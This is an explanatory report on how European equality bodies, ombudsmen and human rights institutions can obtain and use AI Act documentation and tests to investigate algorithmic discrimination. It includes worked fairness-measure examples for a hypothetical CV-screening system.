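# Can equality bodies and ombudsmen without technical staff scrutinise AI system documentation?

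## Which bodies are these, and what does scrutinising an AI system involve?

Equality bodies, ombudsmen and national human rights institutions are public bodies that protect people's rights rather than regulate products. They take complaints, advise governments and publish reports, and in some countries they decide cases or go to court. Many of the decisions people complain about now depend on software. Welfare agencies use it to choose whom to check for fraud, employment agencies to predict who will find work, and lenders to score borrowers.

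The European Union's 2024 AI Act treats AI systems largely as products. It places duties on a system's provider, the organisation that develops the system and supplies it under its own name. The provider of a "high-risk" system must keep technical documentation covering its purpose, design, data, tests, known limits and risk controls. Article 77 lets rights-protection bodies that a member state has listed request this documentation. Most of the people who would read it are lawyers and caseworkers. How much they can do with it depends partly on technical skill and partly on non-technical matters, such as what their institution can order and what they must legally prove.

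### Five kinds of public body

| Body | Main task | Strongest usual power | Typical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality body | Help victims of discrimination, investigate, promote equal treatment | Opinion or binding decision, depending on the country; court action | Discrimination lawyers, caseworkers |
| Ombudsman | Investigate complaints about public administration | Recommendation, often in a public report | Lawyers, investigators |
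| National human rights institution | Monitor human rights, advise on law and policy | Advice and reports; some also take complaints | Human rights lawyers, policy researchers |
| Data protection authority | Enforce the law on personal data | Orders and fines | Lawyers, often with some technologists |
| Market surveillance authority | Enforce product rules, here those of the AI Act | Tests, corrective action, withdrawal from the market | Inspectors, technical specialists |

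These categories overlap in practice, and a body's name does not reliably show what it can do. The parliamentary assembly (PACE) of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, notes that the structure, mandate and powers of equality bodies vary significantly between member states. France's Defender of Rights is both an ombudsman and an equality body. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman is an equality body despite its title, and Xenidis (2025) reports in *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* that public administrations must answer its requests for information.

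Of the bodies that do not enforce product or data rules, equality bodies tend to have the most legal tools. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* (2024) set minimum standards for them, which member states had until June 2026 to write into national law. Each state must provide for inquiries into suspected discrimination, with effective rights to the necessary information and documents. The equality body must be able to reach a reasoned conclusion, though the state chooses whether that conclusion is binding. The body must also be able to submit observations to a court and do at least one of three other things: sue on behalf of victims, support their claims, or sue in its own name. However, a state may give the inquiry power to another authority, and the equality body then has to ask that authority for the results.

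In *The role of European equality bodies to address algorithmic discrimination*, Capellà Ricart (2024) argues that equality bodies are the institutions best placed to deal with discriminatory algorithms because they can obtain information, issue decisions and litigate. She adds that they also need independence, staff, technology and money, which they do not always have.

Ombudsmen usually have wide rights to see a public authority's files but little power to make it act, so they rely on reasoned criticism, publicity and the attention of parliament. Human rights institutions often work at an earlier stage. In 2024, 26 of them took part in impact assessments or analyses of draft laws, according to Agence Europe's *Development of national human rights institutions is still uneven*. This work can shape the rules for an AI system before anyone builds it, but it does not involve finding out what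 a working system does.

Data protection authorities are rights-protection bodies only in a wider sense, but they have stronger powers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, they can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They can also order disclosure. Xenidis recounts an Austrian case in which a telecoms company refused a woman a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit score. She went to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet, the firm behind the score, to give her meaningful information about its logic. The firm objected that this would reveal trade secrets, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice.

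Market surveillance authorities come from product safety. Under the AI Act, they can evaluate a risky system and require its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. *European policy guidelines on AI and algorithm-driven discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025) describes how France has spread AI Act tasks over more than ten authorities, including its data protection authority, so one institution can hold both roles.

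During the negotiations over the AI Act, Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, proposed a division of labour in its *AIA Trilogues Key messages* (2023). Supervisory authorities would bring technical expertise, while equality bodies would bring legal expertise and long experience of complaints. This is a fair description of their expertise, but it also means that the body most likely to recognise discrimination often can't examine how a system works technically.

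### Discrimination, and who has to prove it

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex, ethnic origin or disability. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule or practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification.

A warehouse hiring packers discriminates directly if it turns women away. If it instead takes only applicants taller than 1.75 metres, it applies the same rule to everyone, but perhaps 60% of men and only 10% of women pass. The rule is then indirectly discriminatory unless the warehouse can justify it, for instance by showing that shorter people cannot do the work safely even with a step stool.

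Under EU law, a woman whom the warehouse rejects has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the pass rates may well be enough. She does not have to prove a motive. If she establishes such facts, the warehouse must prove that it did not discriminate.

Software that scores applications can raise the same legal question as the height rule. The software may have no data on an applicant's sex, yet it may give people lower scores for career breaks or part-time work, which are more common among women. Xenidis calls this proxy discrimination, where seemingly neutral data carry an existing inequality into the result. The shared legal question is the best reason to think that lawyers without technical training might be able to scrutinise such software. They do not always have to explain how a model works, because if they can show a suspicious disparity, the organisation has to explain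 it.

In practice, the burden of proof can be hard to shift. National experts told Xenidis that courts sometimes demand a lot of evidence first. People also need to know how others fared. A rejected packer can look around the waiting room and notice who is tall, but someone given a low score by a computer sees only that score. Xenidis uses the researchers Milano and Prunkl's term "epistemic fragmentation" for the way algorithmic decisions isolate people, so that they cannot compare their experiences.

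An equality body can partly overcome the limits an individual applicant faces, because it hears from many complainants and can demand information that no single applicant would get. It may not need a complainant at all. The EU's Court of Justice has confirmed, in a case that an equality body brought in its own name, that a court can find discrimination without an identified victim.

Ombudsmen usually ask the broader question of whether an authority acted lawfully and fairly. An authority can fail this test even if its system treats every group alike, for example if the system bills people for money they do not owe.

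### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about an AI system comes in roughly four depths.

Reading documents is the shallowest form of scrutiny. Documents can show what the developer meant the system to do, which data it used, which groups it tested and which risks it knew about. Some design choices look doubtful on paper. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as a "like" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider who had seen that weighting early on could have asked for a justification without running any code. But a description does not determine how a system behaves, because developers can follow the same procedure and produce models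 that differ in accuracy and fairness. Under the AI Act, providers in most cases assess their own systems, which Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025) describes as weaker oversight than an outside assessment.

Outcome data are records of what the system decided about real people, and they can show that one group fares worse than another. For automated hiring tools, New York City requires an independent auditor to calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, along with "impact ratios", which divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. In the warehouse the women's impact ratio would be 10% divided by 60%, or about 0.17, which a caseworker can calculate. With several hundred applicants, the caseworker would hardly need a statistician to interpret a gap of this size, but with a dozen it might be luck.

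The method fails if nobody recorded which group each person belongs to, and New York's rules do not let auditors guess the missing information. Outcome data also do not show whether a difference between groups came from the software or from the managers who acted on its scores.

Black-box testing means feeding the system inputs and studying its outputs. A tester might submit the same application twice, changing only the career break, so that any difference in the score comes from the system and not from differences between real applicants. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car and argue that black-box access is the least an auditor should accept. Testers can try cases that have not yet arisen, and they do not necessarily need much technical skill. But they learn only about the inputs they think to try.

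White-box access is access to a system's internals, such as its code and parameters (the numbers a model has learned). It can help explain why a system behaves as it does and reveal failures that ordinary test cases miss, but using it requires specialists. Definitions of white-box access differ. Cen and Alur include the source code and the training procedure, but typically not the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) places source code, training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

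These two papers mostly answer different questions about black-box testing, although their titles suggest a disagreement. Cen and Alur set a minimum, and concede that such tests cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues ask what a rigorous audit needs, and warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning.

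Evidence from deeper inside an AI system is not always more useful to a rights-protection body. A memo may establish what a ministry knew and when, which the model's parameters will not. A spreadsheet of decisions may be more useful than either for checking whether women are being disadvantaged.

### When scrutiny counts as meaningful

In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note*, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) wants bodies like itself to be able to "obtain, understand and use" AI Act documentation. A body could understand a file fully and still change nothing, so "use" needs a concrete definition, which four tests provide.

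1. Could the body detect a harm that nobody had reported? PACE wants equality bodies to act as independent "alert mechanisms" that spot emerging patterns. Xenidis found that they often depend on journalists, specialist campaign groups or informal contacts to learn of possible cases, because they first have to know that a system exists.
2. Could it confirm or refute a particular complaint? Refuting matters too. A body that can only ever voice suspicion is not much use to the complainant, and it is unfair to the organisation.
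3. Could it challenge the organisation's own account? That requires something to check the account against. In the Austrian credit case, the information that the woman received suggested a very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had marked her as a bad risk. Reading the disclosure more carefully would not have exposed the mismatch; it showed up only against the refusal.
4. Could it obtain a change, such as a corrected decision, compensation or the end of the system? The body might order this itself, win it in court or persuade another authority to act.

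A body can pass some of these and fail others. An ombudsman may demolish an agency's story and then watch the agency carry on.

When a body fails, it may lack access, technical skill, or either legal power or the will to use it, and each problem needs a different remedy. Hiring a data scientist, for example, doesn't help a body that cannot get the documents. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1196* (2026) contains separate questions for equality bodies on how often they get the documents they need, how adequate their resources are for assessing automated systems, and how far public authorities follow their opinions. The first answers are not due until June 2031, so for now evidence on these problems has to come from individual cases.

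A body with no technical staff may still have access to technical help. In the Austrian dispute, a court appointed an expert to work out what the credit firm would have to disclose. France keeps a pool of about 20 data scientists, PEReN, that the Defender of Rights can call on. Shrishak and Pénicaud say equality bodies can either hire technologists or make sure that someone on staff can choose outside experts and work with them. In either case, they want enough of the lawyers to have a basic understanding of how AI systems work.

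Someone has to notice that a complaint involves an algorithm, ask a question that an expert can answer, and judge whether the reply settles the legal point. After investigating the country's childcare benefits system, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that it should ideally train its staff lawyers and employ its own data scientists for such cases.

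## What documents and tests can these bodies demand by law?

Rights-protection bodies in the European Union have two legal routes to an AI system's documentation. Article 77 of the AI Act gives them access to documents created under the Act, and lets them ask for tests when the documents are not enough. Other laws, such as anti-discrimination law and the GDPR, give many of them investigative powers. The EU rewrote part of Article 77 in July 2026, a few weeks before the article began to apply, and postponed most of the duties that would produce the documents.

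### Who can use Article 77

Article 77 covers national public bodies that supervise or enforce EU law protecting fundamental rights. Each member state had to publish a list of these bodies by 2 November 2024. European Commission staff wrote an interpretative note on which bodies belong on the lists, as Bertuzzi reported in *European Commission clarifies fundamental rights supervisors’ role under EU’s AI Act* (2024). Γυφτοκώστα (Gyftokosta, 2025) reprints the note in *Αρχές για τα θεμελιώδη δικαιώματα άρθρου 77 του Κανονισμού για την ΤΝ*, a study for the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis.

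According to the note, a body needs a direct legal mandate to check or enforce compliance with this kind of law, and a purely advisory role is not enough. It does not need the power to issue binding decisions, so an equality body that can only investigate is eligible. A national human rights institution is eligible if it supervises human rights legislation and can conduct investigations. Courts fall outside Article 77 because they can already order evidence under their own procedures. The powers come directly from the Act, so a listed body does not have to wait for national legislation.

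Γυφτοκώστα found that 25 of the 27 member states had listed 210 authorities between them by May 2025. Italy and Hungary had listed none, and she notes that they faced no EU penalty. Data protection authorities appeared on the lists of 21 countries, ombudsmen on 18, equality bodies on 14 and human rights institutions on 7. The figure for equality bodies probably understates their coverage, since one institution can do two jobs. The Greek Ombudsman, for example, also monitors equal treatment in private companies. Belgium, Germany and Spain each listed more than 20 authorities, which she attributes to how those countries divide up government, not to greater respect for rights.

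### What a body can ask for

Suppose a warehouse buys software to rank applicants for packing jobs, and women complain that it gives them low scores. The equality body wants to see the technical documentation, but the software's developer has it, not the warehouse.

Under the 2024 text, the equality body could request any documentation "created or maintained under this Regulation". It had to inform the market surveillance authority, but the text did not require it to send the request to that authority. In its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), Ireland's human rights commission (IHREC) read this as a right to approach the developer directly.

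*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI or AI Omnibus, changed the procedure so that an equality body now asks the market surveillance authority for the documents. That authority must grant access, and if it does not have the documents, it must request them from the provider or the deployer "where necessary and without undue delay".

| | 2024 text | Text since July 2026 |
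|---|---|---|
| Whom the body asks | Not specified | The market surveillance authority |
| Systems covered by the right to documents | High-risk systems listed in Annex III | No such limit |
| Material covered | Documentation under the Act | Information or documentation under the Act |
| Form | Accessible language and format | Accessible language and machine-readable format, sent electronically |
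| Duties of the market surveillance authority | Organise tests on request | Grant access, cooperate closely, organise tests on request |
| Systems covered by the right to request tests | High-risk systems | High-risk systems |

Readers who look up the article online may find outdated text. The European Commission's *Article 77* page has carried the 2024 wording under a notice that it is out of date, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows the new first paragraph followed directly by the old one.

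Annex III is the Act's list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit decisions and law enforcement. IHREC welcomed the removal of the Annex III limit, although it opposed most of the other changes. The gain is modest, because the Act requires far less paperwork for systems that are not high-risk. It may matter most where a provider exempts its own system. The developer of the warehouse software could decide that its product performs only a minor task and so is not high-risk, even though hiring is on the list, but it would have to write down that assessment before selling the product. Under the old wording, it could have argued that Article 77 did not cover a system outside the high-risk category. The equality body can now ask for the assessment through the market surveillance authority.

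An equality body or ombudsman may need to demand a provider's reasons for exempting itself, because the public will see less. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of the European Digital Rights network and other campaign groups, points out that providers who exempt themselves must still register in a public database but no longer have to enter their reasons there.

Under both versions, the body must need the material to fulfil its mandate effectively and must stay within its jurisdiction. An ombudsman who supervises only public administration could not use Article 77 to investigate a private warehouse.

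It is less clear whether the body must also give reasons. By December 2025, a revised draft of the interpretative note was in circulation, and IHREC urged its drafters not to read such a duty into the text. The legislators wrote "reasoned request" into the paragraph on testing but not the paragraph on documents, which suggests the difference was deliberate. But an authority has to be able to tell whether the body needs a company's trade secrets before handing them over, and IHREC itself accepted "a minimum degree of reasoning". The Omnibus did not settle the point. A short letter that identifies the complaint, the suspected discrimination and the relevance of the documents should satisfy either reading, and a lawyer can write it without technical help.

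### Accessible to whom?

For a body without technical staff, the most promising words in Article 77 are "in accessible language". While legislators were still negotiating the Act, Equinet made a similar request in *Ensuring European AI that Protects and Promotes Equality for All* (2023), asking for information that is "practically useable" in equality bodies' work.

IHREC takes the phrase to mean that legal and human rights experts who are not AI experts must be able to understand the material. It wants the requesting body to choose the form. A body with a data scientist could ask for the raw files, and a body that asked for an accessible version could refuse raw data. IHREC complained that the draft note did not mention the safeguard.

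IHREC's reading fits the purpose of the article better than a narrower one that a company could offer, in which "accessible language" means only a language the authority's staff can read, such as Greek in Greece. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, explains that the special powers exist because AI systems can be opaque and complex, and translating an incomprehensible file would not make it easier to understand. But neither version of the article requires anyone in particular to write a plain-language explanation.

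The Omnibus replaced "accessible language and format" with "accessible language and machine-readable format", which helps a statistician more than a caseworker, although the caseworker can at least search the file. But it also sends the request to an authority that should have technical specialists and that owes the requesting body "mutual assistance". An equality body could argue that this assistance includes explaining the file. If market surveillance authorities accept that argument, the new procedure could help non-technical bodies more than direct access would have. However, the amended article provides no staff or money for such explanations.

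### When the documents will exist

Article 77 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the duties to create most of the documents do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including the duty to keep technical documentation, until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The European Union legislators justified the delay mainly by saying that the technical standards companies would follow and the national authorities that would supervise those companies were both late. Equinet and ENNHRI had objected to this reasoning in a joint statement of March 2026. They argued that the standards are voluntary, so the legal duties do not depend on them, and that the Commission could have issued common specifications instead. The Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de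 Rechten van de Mens, forwarded the statement to the Senate with its *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026).

The later date also allows more systems to escape the duties, which could matter more than the delay itself. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. If the developer of the warehouse software starts selling it in October 2027 and leaves the design alone, it may never have to produce the file. The exemption covers the type and model of a system, so the developer could keep selling the same product to other warehouses in 2029. As EDRi notes, this gives providers an incentive to get systems onto the market before the deadline. Software rarely stays the same for long, and frequent redesigns would limit the effect, but the Act leaves room to argue over when a change is significant.

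The deadline is firmer for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Their providers and deployers must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems are old. An ombudsman investigating a welfare agency's fraud model will therefore eventually have a file to request, but an equality body investigating a private employer may not.

Until December 2027, a body can use Article 77 to request a fairly small set of documents. It can ask for whatever the market surveillance authority has collected on practices that the Act bans outright, because most of those bans have applied since February 2025. It could also try to get records of why sensitive data was needed for bias checks. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems exceptionally use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, as long as they recorded why this was strictly necessary.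 The Omnibus extended the permission, with the same condition, to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. An equality body could at least learn from such a record that someone had looked for bias, and would then have good reason to ask what they found. Some providers will also prepare their technical files early, but it is open to argument whether a file that nobody yet has to keep counts as documentation "pursuant to" the Act.

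Requests for tests face a similar problem because Article 77 allows them only for high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among the postponed provisions. A market surveillance authority could reasonably say that it has no duty to organise a test before December 2027.

### The dispute over a single channel

EU legislators presented the new route for requests as a way of "reinforcing cooperation" between the two kinds of authority. They also wanted to prevent overlapping supervision and inconsistent interpretations of the law. Overlap is a practical concern because a developer selling hiring software in Germany could, in principle, receive separate requests for the same file from more than 20 listed bodies. IHREC, one of nine listed bodies in Ireland, had warned of duplicate requests and suggested a single national gateway for notifications and cooperation.

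IHREC objected that the Omnibus would make the market surveillance authority a "gatekeeper" that might be slow or short of staff, refuse access, or pass on only part of what it had. Equinet and ENNHRI made the same points in their joint statement. They also objected to new wording under which the authority grants access "subject to the conditions specified in this Article", because they feared that authorities would use this phrase to impose limits of their own. Campaigners said in Amnesty International's *Open Letter* that the positions of all three EU institutions seriously weakened the oversight powers of fundamental rights bodies.

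The final text of Article 77 leaves all the other powers of rights-protection bodies intact. Its amended first paragraph is "without prejudice to the competences, tasks, powers and independence" of these bodies, and the preamble states that they keep any existing power to request information directly from companies and public authorities. EDRi acknowledged this but still called the result disappointing, because the AI Act itself now offers only what EDRi termed an "indirect cooperation model".

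A promise to preserve a body's other powers is good enough if those powers are already strong. According to Γυφτοκώστα, the Greek data protection authority can inspect premises without notice and seize files, so it keeps the powers it needs. But the Commission staff's 2024 note explained that Article 77 exists because some authorities "may not have such powers under national law". The promise preserves very little for those authorities, which can get access only through the market surveillance authority.

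How serious this is will depend on how far the authorities cooperate. A cooperative authority could save a small equality body months of correspondence with a foreign software company. But the article sets no fixed deadline for granting access and no procedure for appealing against a refusal, so an uncooperative authority could do real damage.

For some products, the relevant authority may not be national. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office then acts as a market surveillance authority, so an ombudsman might have to send the request there. Information that the AI Office obtains through its new investigative powers may be used "only for the purpose of this Regulation". The AI Office could argue that a national discrimination case is a different purpose,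 although an equality body could reply that Article 77 is part of the same regulation.

### Powers under other laws

Two EU directives of May 2024 give equality bodies their most important other powers. Directive 2024/1499 covers discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin, and discrimination in employment based on religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation. It also covers equal treatment of women and men in social security and in access to goods and services. Directive 2024/1500 covers equal treatment of women and men in employment, so it would apply to the women who complained about the warehouse. The EU needed two directives because these fields fall under different legislative procedures.

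Directive 2024/1499 requires states to provide for inquiries into suspected discrimination, with effective rights to information. Equinet and ENNHRI argued in their joint statement that forcing equality bodies to go through another authority could conflict with this requirement. The final text of Article 77 largely avoids a direct conflict, because equality bodies keep their rights under the directive. Unlike the powers in Article 77, these rights apply regardless of whether a system is high-risk or when it came onto the market, and they cover material unrelated to the AI Act. An equality body could ask the warehouse for the number of men and women who applied and were hired, its contract with the developer, and its instructions to the managers who use the scores. Until the end of 2027, the directive will usually be the better route.

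This route has two weaknesses. First, the organisation under investigation can hand over only what it has, and a warehouse that bought software off the shelf is unlikely to have the developer's tests or a description of the training data. Article 77 can fill this gap. Second, the route depends on how each parliament has written the directives into national law. Where a different authority holds the inquiry power, the equality body has to ask one institution for the results of an inquiry and another for the AI documentation.

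According to IHREC's summary, the directives also require states to give equality bodies the independence and adequate human, technical and financial resources to perform their tasks effectively. IHREC argues that listing an equality body under Article 77 gives it new work, including involvement in technical tests, and that the state must fund it accordingly. This may be an equality body's strongest legal argument for hiring a technologist, but a finance ministry could easily dispute what counts as "adequate".

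Human rights institutions have a weaker claim to documents. The accreditation standards that apply the UN's Paris Principles call for these institutions to have free access to documents without prior written notice. Equinet and ENNHRI cited these standards when arguing against the Omnibus, but the standards do not bind software companies, and an institution needs a national law to enforce them.

### Confidentiality

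The confidentiality rules in Article 78 apply to anything a body obtains under Article 77. They protect trade secrets, intellectual property, public and national security, and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings. This is a problem for ombudsmen, because a public report is less persuasive if it cannot describe the evidence. Equality bodies may face the same problem when they want to use a provider's test results in court. A body would benefit from settling early which facts it may publish, and from looking for the same facts in unrestricted sources.

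The rules are tighter for systems that police, border, migration and asylum authorities use. Where disclosure could endanger public or national security interests, information cannot be disclosed until the national authority that supplied it and the deployer have been consulted. Γυφτοκώστα reads this as, in effect, a requirement for approval. She adds that the market surveillance authority must visit these authorities' premises to see the technical file, so the rights-protection body learns about such systems only through the market surveillance authority. On her reading, this single channel already existed for some of the most intrusive uses of AI before the Omnibus extended it to the rest.

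IHREC points out that Article 77 bodies cannot directly access the restricted sections of the EU's database of high-risk systems. It proposed that market surveillance authorities give these bodies detailed summaries or redacted extracts, and that a body be able to seek directions from a court if it and the authority disagree about confidentiality.

### Information that a body does not have to request

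A right to request documents is of little use to a body that does not know a system exists. Three other articles of the Act partly address this. A market surveillance authority that receives a report of a serious incident must inform the Article 77 bodies. An authority that finds that a system poses a risk to fundamental rights must also inform these bodies and cooperate fully with them. If a system complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights, the authority must consult the bodies whose mandate covers those rights.

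A "serious incident" can be physical harm, but also a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A malfunction in the warehouse software that unlawfully disadvantaged women would count.

All three duties depend on a technical authority recognising a legal problem, which may be what it is least equipped to do. IHREC therefore asked for early referrals, in which the market surveillance authority would pass on signs of a possible rights problem before deciding whether to investigate. IHREC also wanted reports of serious incidents to arrive on the same or next working day.

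### Asking for a test

If the documents are "insufficient to ascertain" whether someone has broken the law protecting fundamental rights, the body can make a reasoned request for testing. The market surveillance authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and with the body's "close involvement". The Omnibus did not change this provision, which does not specify how closely the test must examine the system. An authority might run a set of invented applications through the warehouse software or examine its code.

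This may be the most valuable part of Article 77 for a body without technical staff, because someone else does the technical work. But to show that the documents are insufficient, the body first has to obtain them and understand them well enough to say what is missing.

IHREC has proposed a way around this. It says that documentation is insufficient if the facts needed to assess a breach are missing, unclear or inconsistent, for example where the data came from, how well they represent the population, or how error rates differ between protected groups. It also argues that inaccessible documentation is "by definition" insufficient. The wording gives this some support, because the testing paragraph refers to "the documentation referred to in paragraph 1", and paragraph 1 entitles the body to documentation in accessible language. A file that no lawyer can follow is arguably not the documentation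 that the body was entitled to receive.

A market surveillance authority could reasonably reply that when a body cannot understand a file, the natural remedy is a clearer file. Tests cost money and take up specialists' time, so the authority could first offer a meeting with its engineers. That meeting might answer the legal question without a test, and if it does not, the body will have a much better argument for one.

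"Close involvement" is the other disputed phrase. According to IHREC, in the revised draft of the interpretative note it meant that the authority consults the body on the test plan, shares detailed outputs and conclusions with it, and deals with a named contact person at the body. IHREC wanted involvement at every stage. A legal body can probably contribute most to the test plan. Engineers working alone might check whether the warehouse software accurately predicts who will be a good packer, which is little evidence of whether it treats women fairly.

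The draft also made a "reasonable time" depend on the urgency and complexity of the case and on the authority's capacity. The capacity criterion is a weak point, because an authority could make applicants wait for as long as it is understaffed. IHREC asked for two more criteria, the severity of the risk and the likely impact on people, as well as indicative outer time limits and a fast track for urgent risks.

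A caseworker does not need to know how a model works to write a usable request for testing. In the warehouse case, she could say that the file gives the software's overall accuracy but no results by sex, and that the complainants all had career breaks. She could then ask the authority to run applications that differ only in the career break, and to report how far the scores fall and how many applicants would drop below the interview threshold.

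## What can a reader without technical training find in the documentation?

A lawyer who has never written code can learn from the documentation of a high-risk AI system what the provider built it to do, which risks the provider recognised, and often whether the results differ between men and women. Judging whether the provider measured fairness sensibly or tested the system on suitable data is harder and usually takes a specialist. Few complete files can exist before the postponed duties begin, so what follows mainly describes the legal requirements.

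Mittelstadt's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2024), commissioned by Equinet, is a guide for readers without technical training. It describes the AI Act as it stood before the 2026 amendments.

### What the file should contain

The file on an AI system consists of several documents written by two organisations. Annex IV of the Act sets the minimum contents of the provider's technical documentation, and other articles cover the rest of the file.

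| Document | Author | Main contents | What it can reveal about discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description | Provider | Intended purpose, forms of use, expected accuracy | Whether an organisation uses the system for something else |
| Data description | Provider | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the data | Missing groups; old human decisions that the system imitates |
| Test results | Provider | Accuracy, overall and for specific groups; possible discriminatory impacts | Gaps between groups |
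| Instructions for use | Provider, for the deployer | Known limits, foreseeable misuse, how to interpret results | Warnings that the deployer ignored |
| Risk management records | Provider | Foreseeable risks to rights, countermeasures, tests of those countermeasures | What the provider knew, and what it did |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Some deployers | How the system will be used, who is affected, specific risks, human oversight | Whom the deployer expected to be at risk |
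| Monitoring data | Provider, partly from deployers | Performance after the launch | Gaps that appear only in real use |

The instructions for use are a good place to start, because the provider writes them for customers. Under the Act's preamble, they should be comprehensible to those customers and, where appropriate, include examples. A caseworker can compare them with the complaint. For example, the provider may warn that scores are unreliable for people with gaps in their work history, while an employer rejects such people on the score alone. A caseworker can spot this important conflict without technical knowledge.

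The data description takes more effort. Mittelstadt expects providers to use two formats already common in the industry: "datasheets", which describe a dataset, and "model cards", which describe how a trained model performs and for whom. Both are fairly short and standardised. A reader can look for who labelled the data. For example, software that selects job applicants may learn from thousands of old applications, each marked "suitable" or "unsuitable". If the company's recruiters supplied those labels, the software has learned to imitate the recruiters, including any prejudices they had.

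Risk management records show which risks the provider foresaw. If they mention that the system could disadvantage women who have taken career breaks, the reader can check what the provider did about it and whether the remedy worked. If they don't, an equality body can ask why the provider missed such an obvious risk.

Impact assessments will be missing from many investigations. Only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance have to write them, so most private employers are exempt. The deployer also writes the assessment before using the system, so it is a forecast. Mittelstadt worries that the official template, a questionnaire, will reduce the assessment to box-ticking. But he thinks an assessment is the quickest way to learn how an organisation plans to use a system, and the organisation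 has to answer for discrimination.

Monitoring data are the part of the file most likely to describe what happens to real people. They matter most for systems that keep learning after launch, because these can reinforce their own mistakes. For example, if recruitment software shortlists few women with career breaks, it will collect little evidence that such women do the job well. Providers must address this risk of a "feedback loop" in their documentation.

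### A CV-screening file and a calculator

Suppose an employer buys software that reads CVs and picks people to interview. The provider tested it on 10,000 old applications before selling it, and reports 91% accuracy and the results below. The figures in this example are invented.

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6,000 | 1,200 | 20% |
| Women | 4,000 | 640 | 16% |
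| – women with a career break | 800 | 64 | 8% |
| – other women | 3,200 | 576 | 18% |

A lawyer can divide 16% by 20% to get a ratio of 0.80. For women with a career break, the ratio is 8% to 20%, or 0.40. A provider who published only the first ratio would hide the group that fared worst. Mittelstadt warns that this can easily happen because providers tend to test one characteristic at a time. A system can look acceptable for women and for Black applicants while treating Black women badly.

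The table also shows how much of the gap career breaks could explain. At the men's rate, the software would have shortlisted 800 women, 160 more than it did. If women with career breaks had done as well as other women, it would have shortlisted 144 of them instead of 64, which accounts for 80 of the 160. An employer's promise to stop penalising career breaks would therefore, if kept, close about half of the gap and raise the ratio only to 0.90.

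The most useful missing figure is the rate for men with career breaks. If it is also about 8%, the software probably treats breaks alike for both sexes, and the case is one of indirect discrimination, provided that more women than men take breaks. If it is 20%, the software may be penalising breaks only in women, which looks much more like direct discrimination. A lawyer would also ask, though an engineer might not, how many of the breaks were maternity leave, because EU law treats less favourable treatment related to maternity leave as sex discrimination in itself.

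The provider calculated the 91% accuracy figure by comparing the software's choices with those of the recruiters who originally handled the applications. The recruiters had also picked 1,840 people, so software that rejected everybody would have agreed with them in 8,160 cases out of 10,000, an accuracy of about 82%. That makes 91% less impressive, and the figure measures only how often the software agreed with the recruiters, not whether either of them chose well.

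None of this proves that a career break lowers anyone's score, because women who have taken breaks may also differ from other women in, for example, how much recent experience they have.

### Where a specialist is needed

The first difficulty is the choice of fairness measure. Researchers have developed hundreds, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. Suppose the recruiters had picked 1,200 men and 640 women, the same numbers as the software, but only 900 of the men and 480 of the women were on both lists.

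| Measure | What it compares | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants whom the software shortlisted | 20% | 16% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of the recruiters' choices whom the software also chose | 75% | 75% |
| Predictive parity | Share of the software's choices whom the recruiters had also chosen | 75% | 75% |
| Overall accuracy equality | How often the software and the recruiters agreed | 90% | 92% |

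The provider could truthfully write that the software meets two well-known standards of fairness and is slightly more accurate for women. But the last three measures assume that the recruiters were right. If the recruiters undervalued women who had taken time off to raise children, the software could copy that bias and still score well on all three.

Mittelstadt calls such measures "bias preserving" because they treat the status quo as a neutral starting point. He considers them relevant to direct discrimination but poorly suited to indirect discrimination, which will be much more common in AI systems. For hiring, he recommends demographic parity, since past decisions may reflect prejudice and there is no agreed record of who was really suitable. Demographic parity seems the better first check here, but a gap in shortlisting may be lawful if, for example, the job requires a forklift licence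 and a smaller share of women than men have one.

The equality body usually cannot calculate other measures itself, because it would need the system or a list of individual results, but it can ask why the provider chose the measures in the file.

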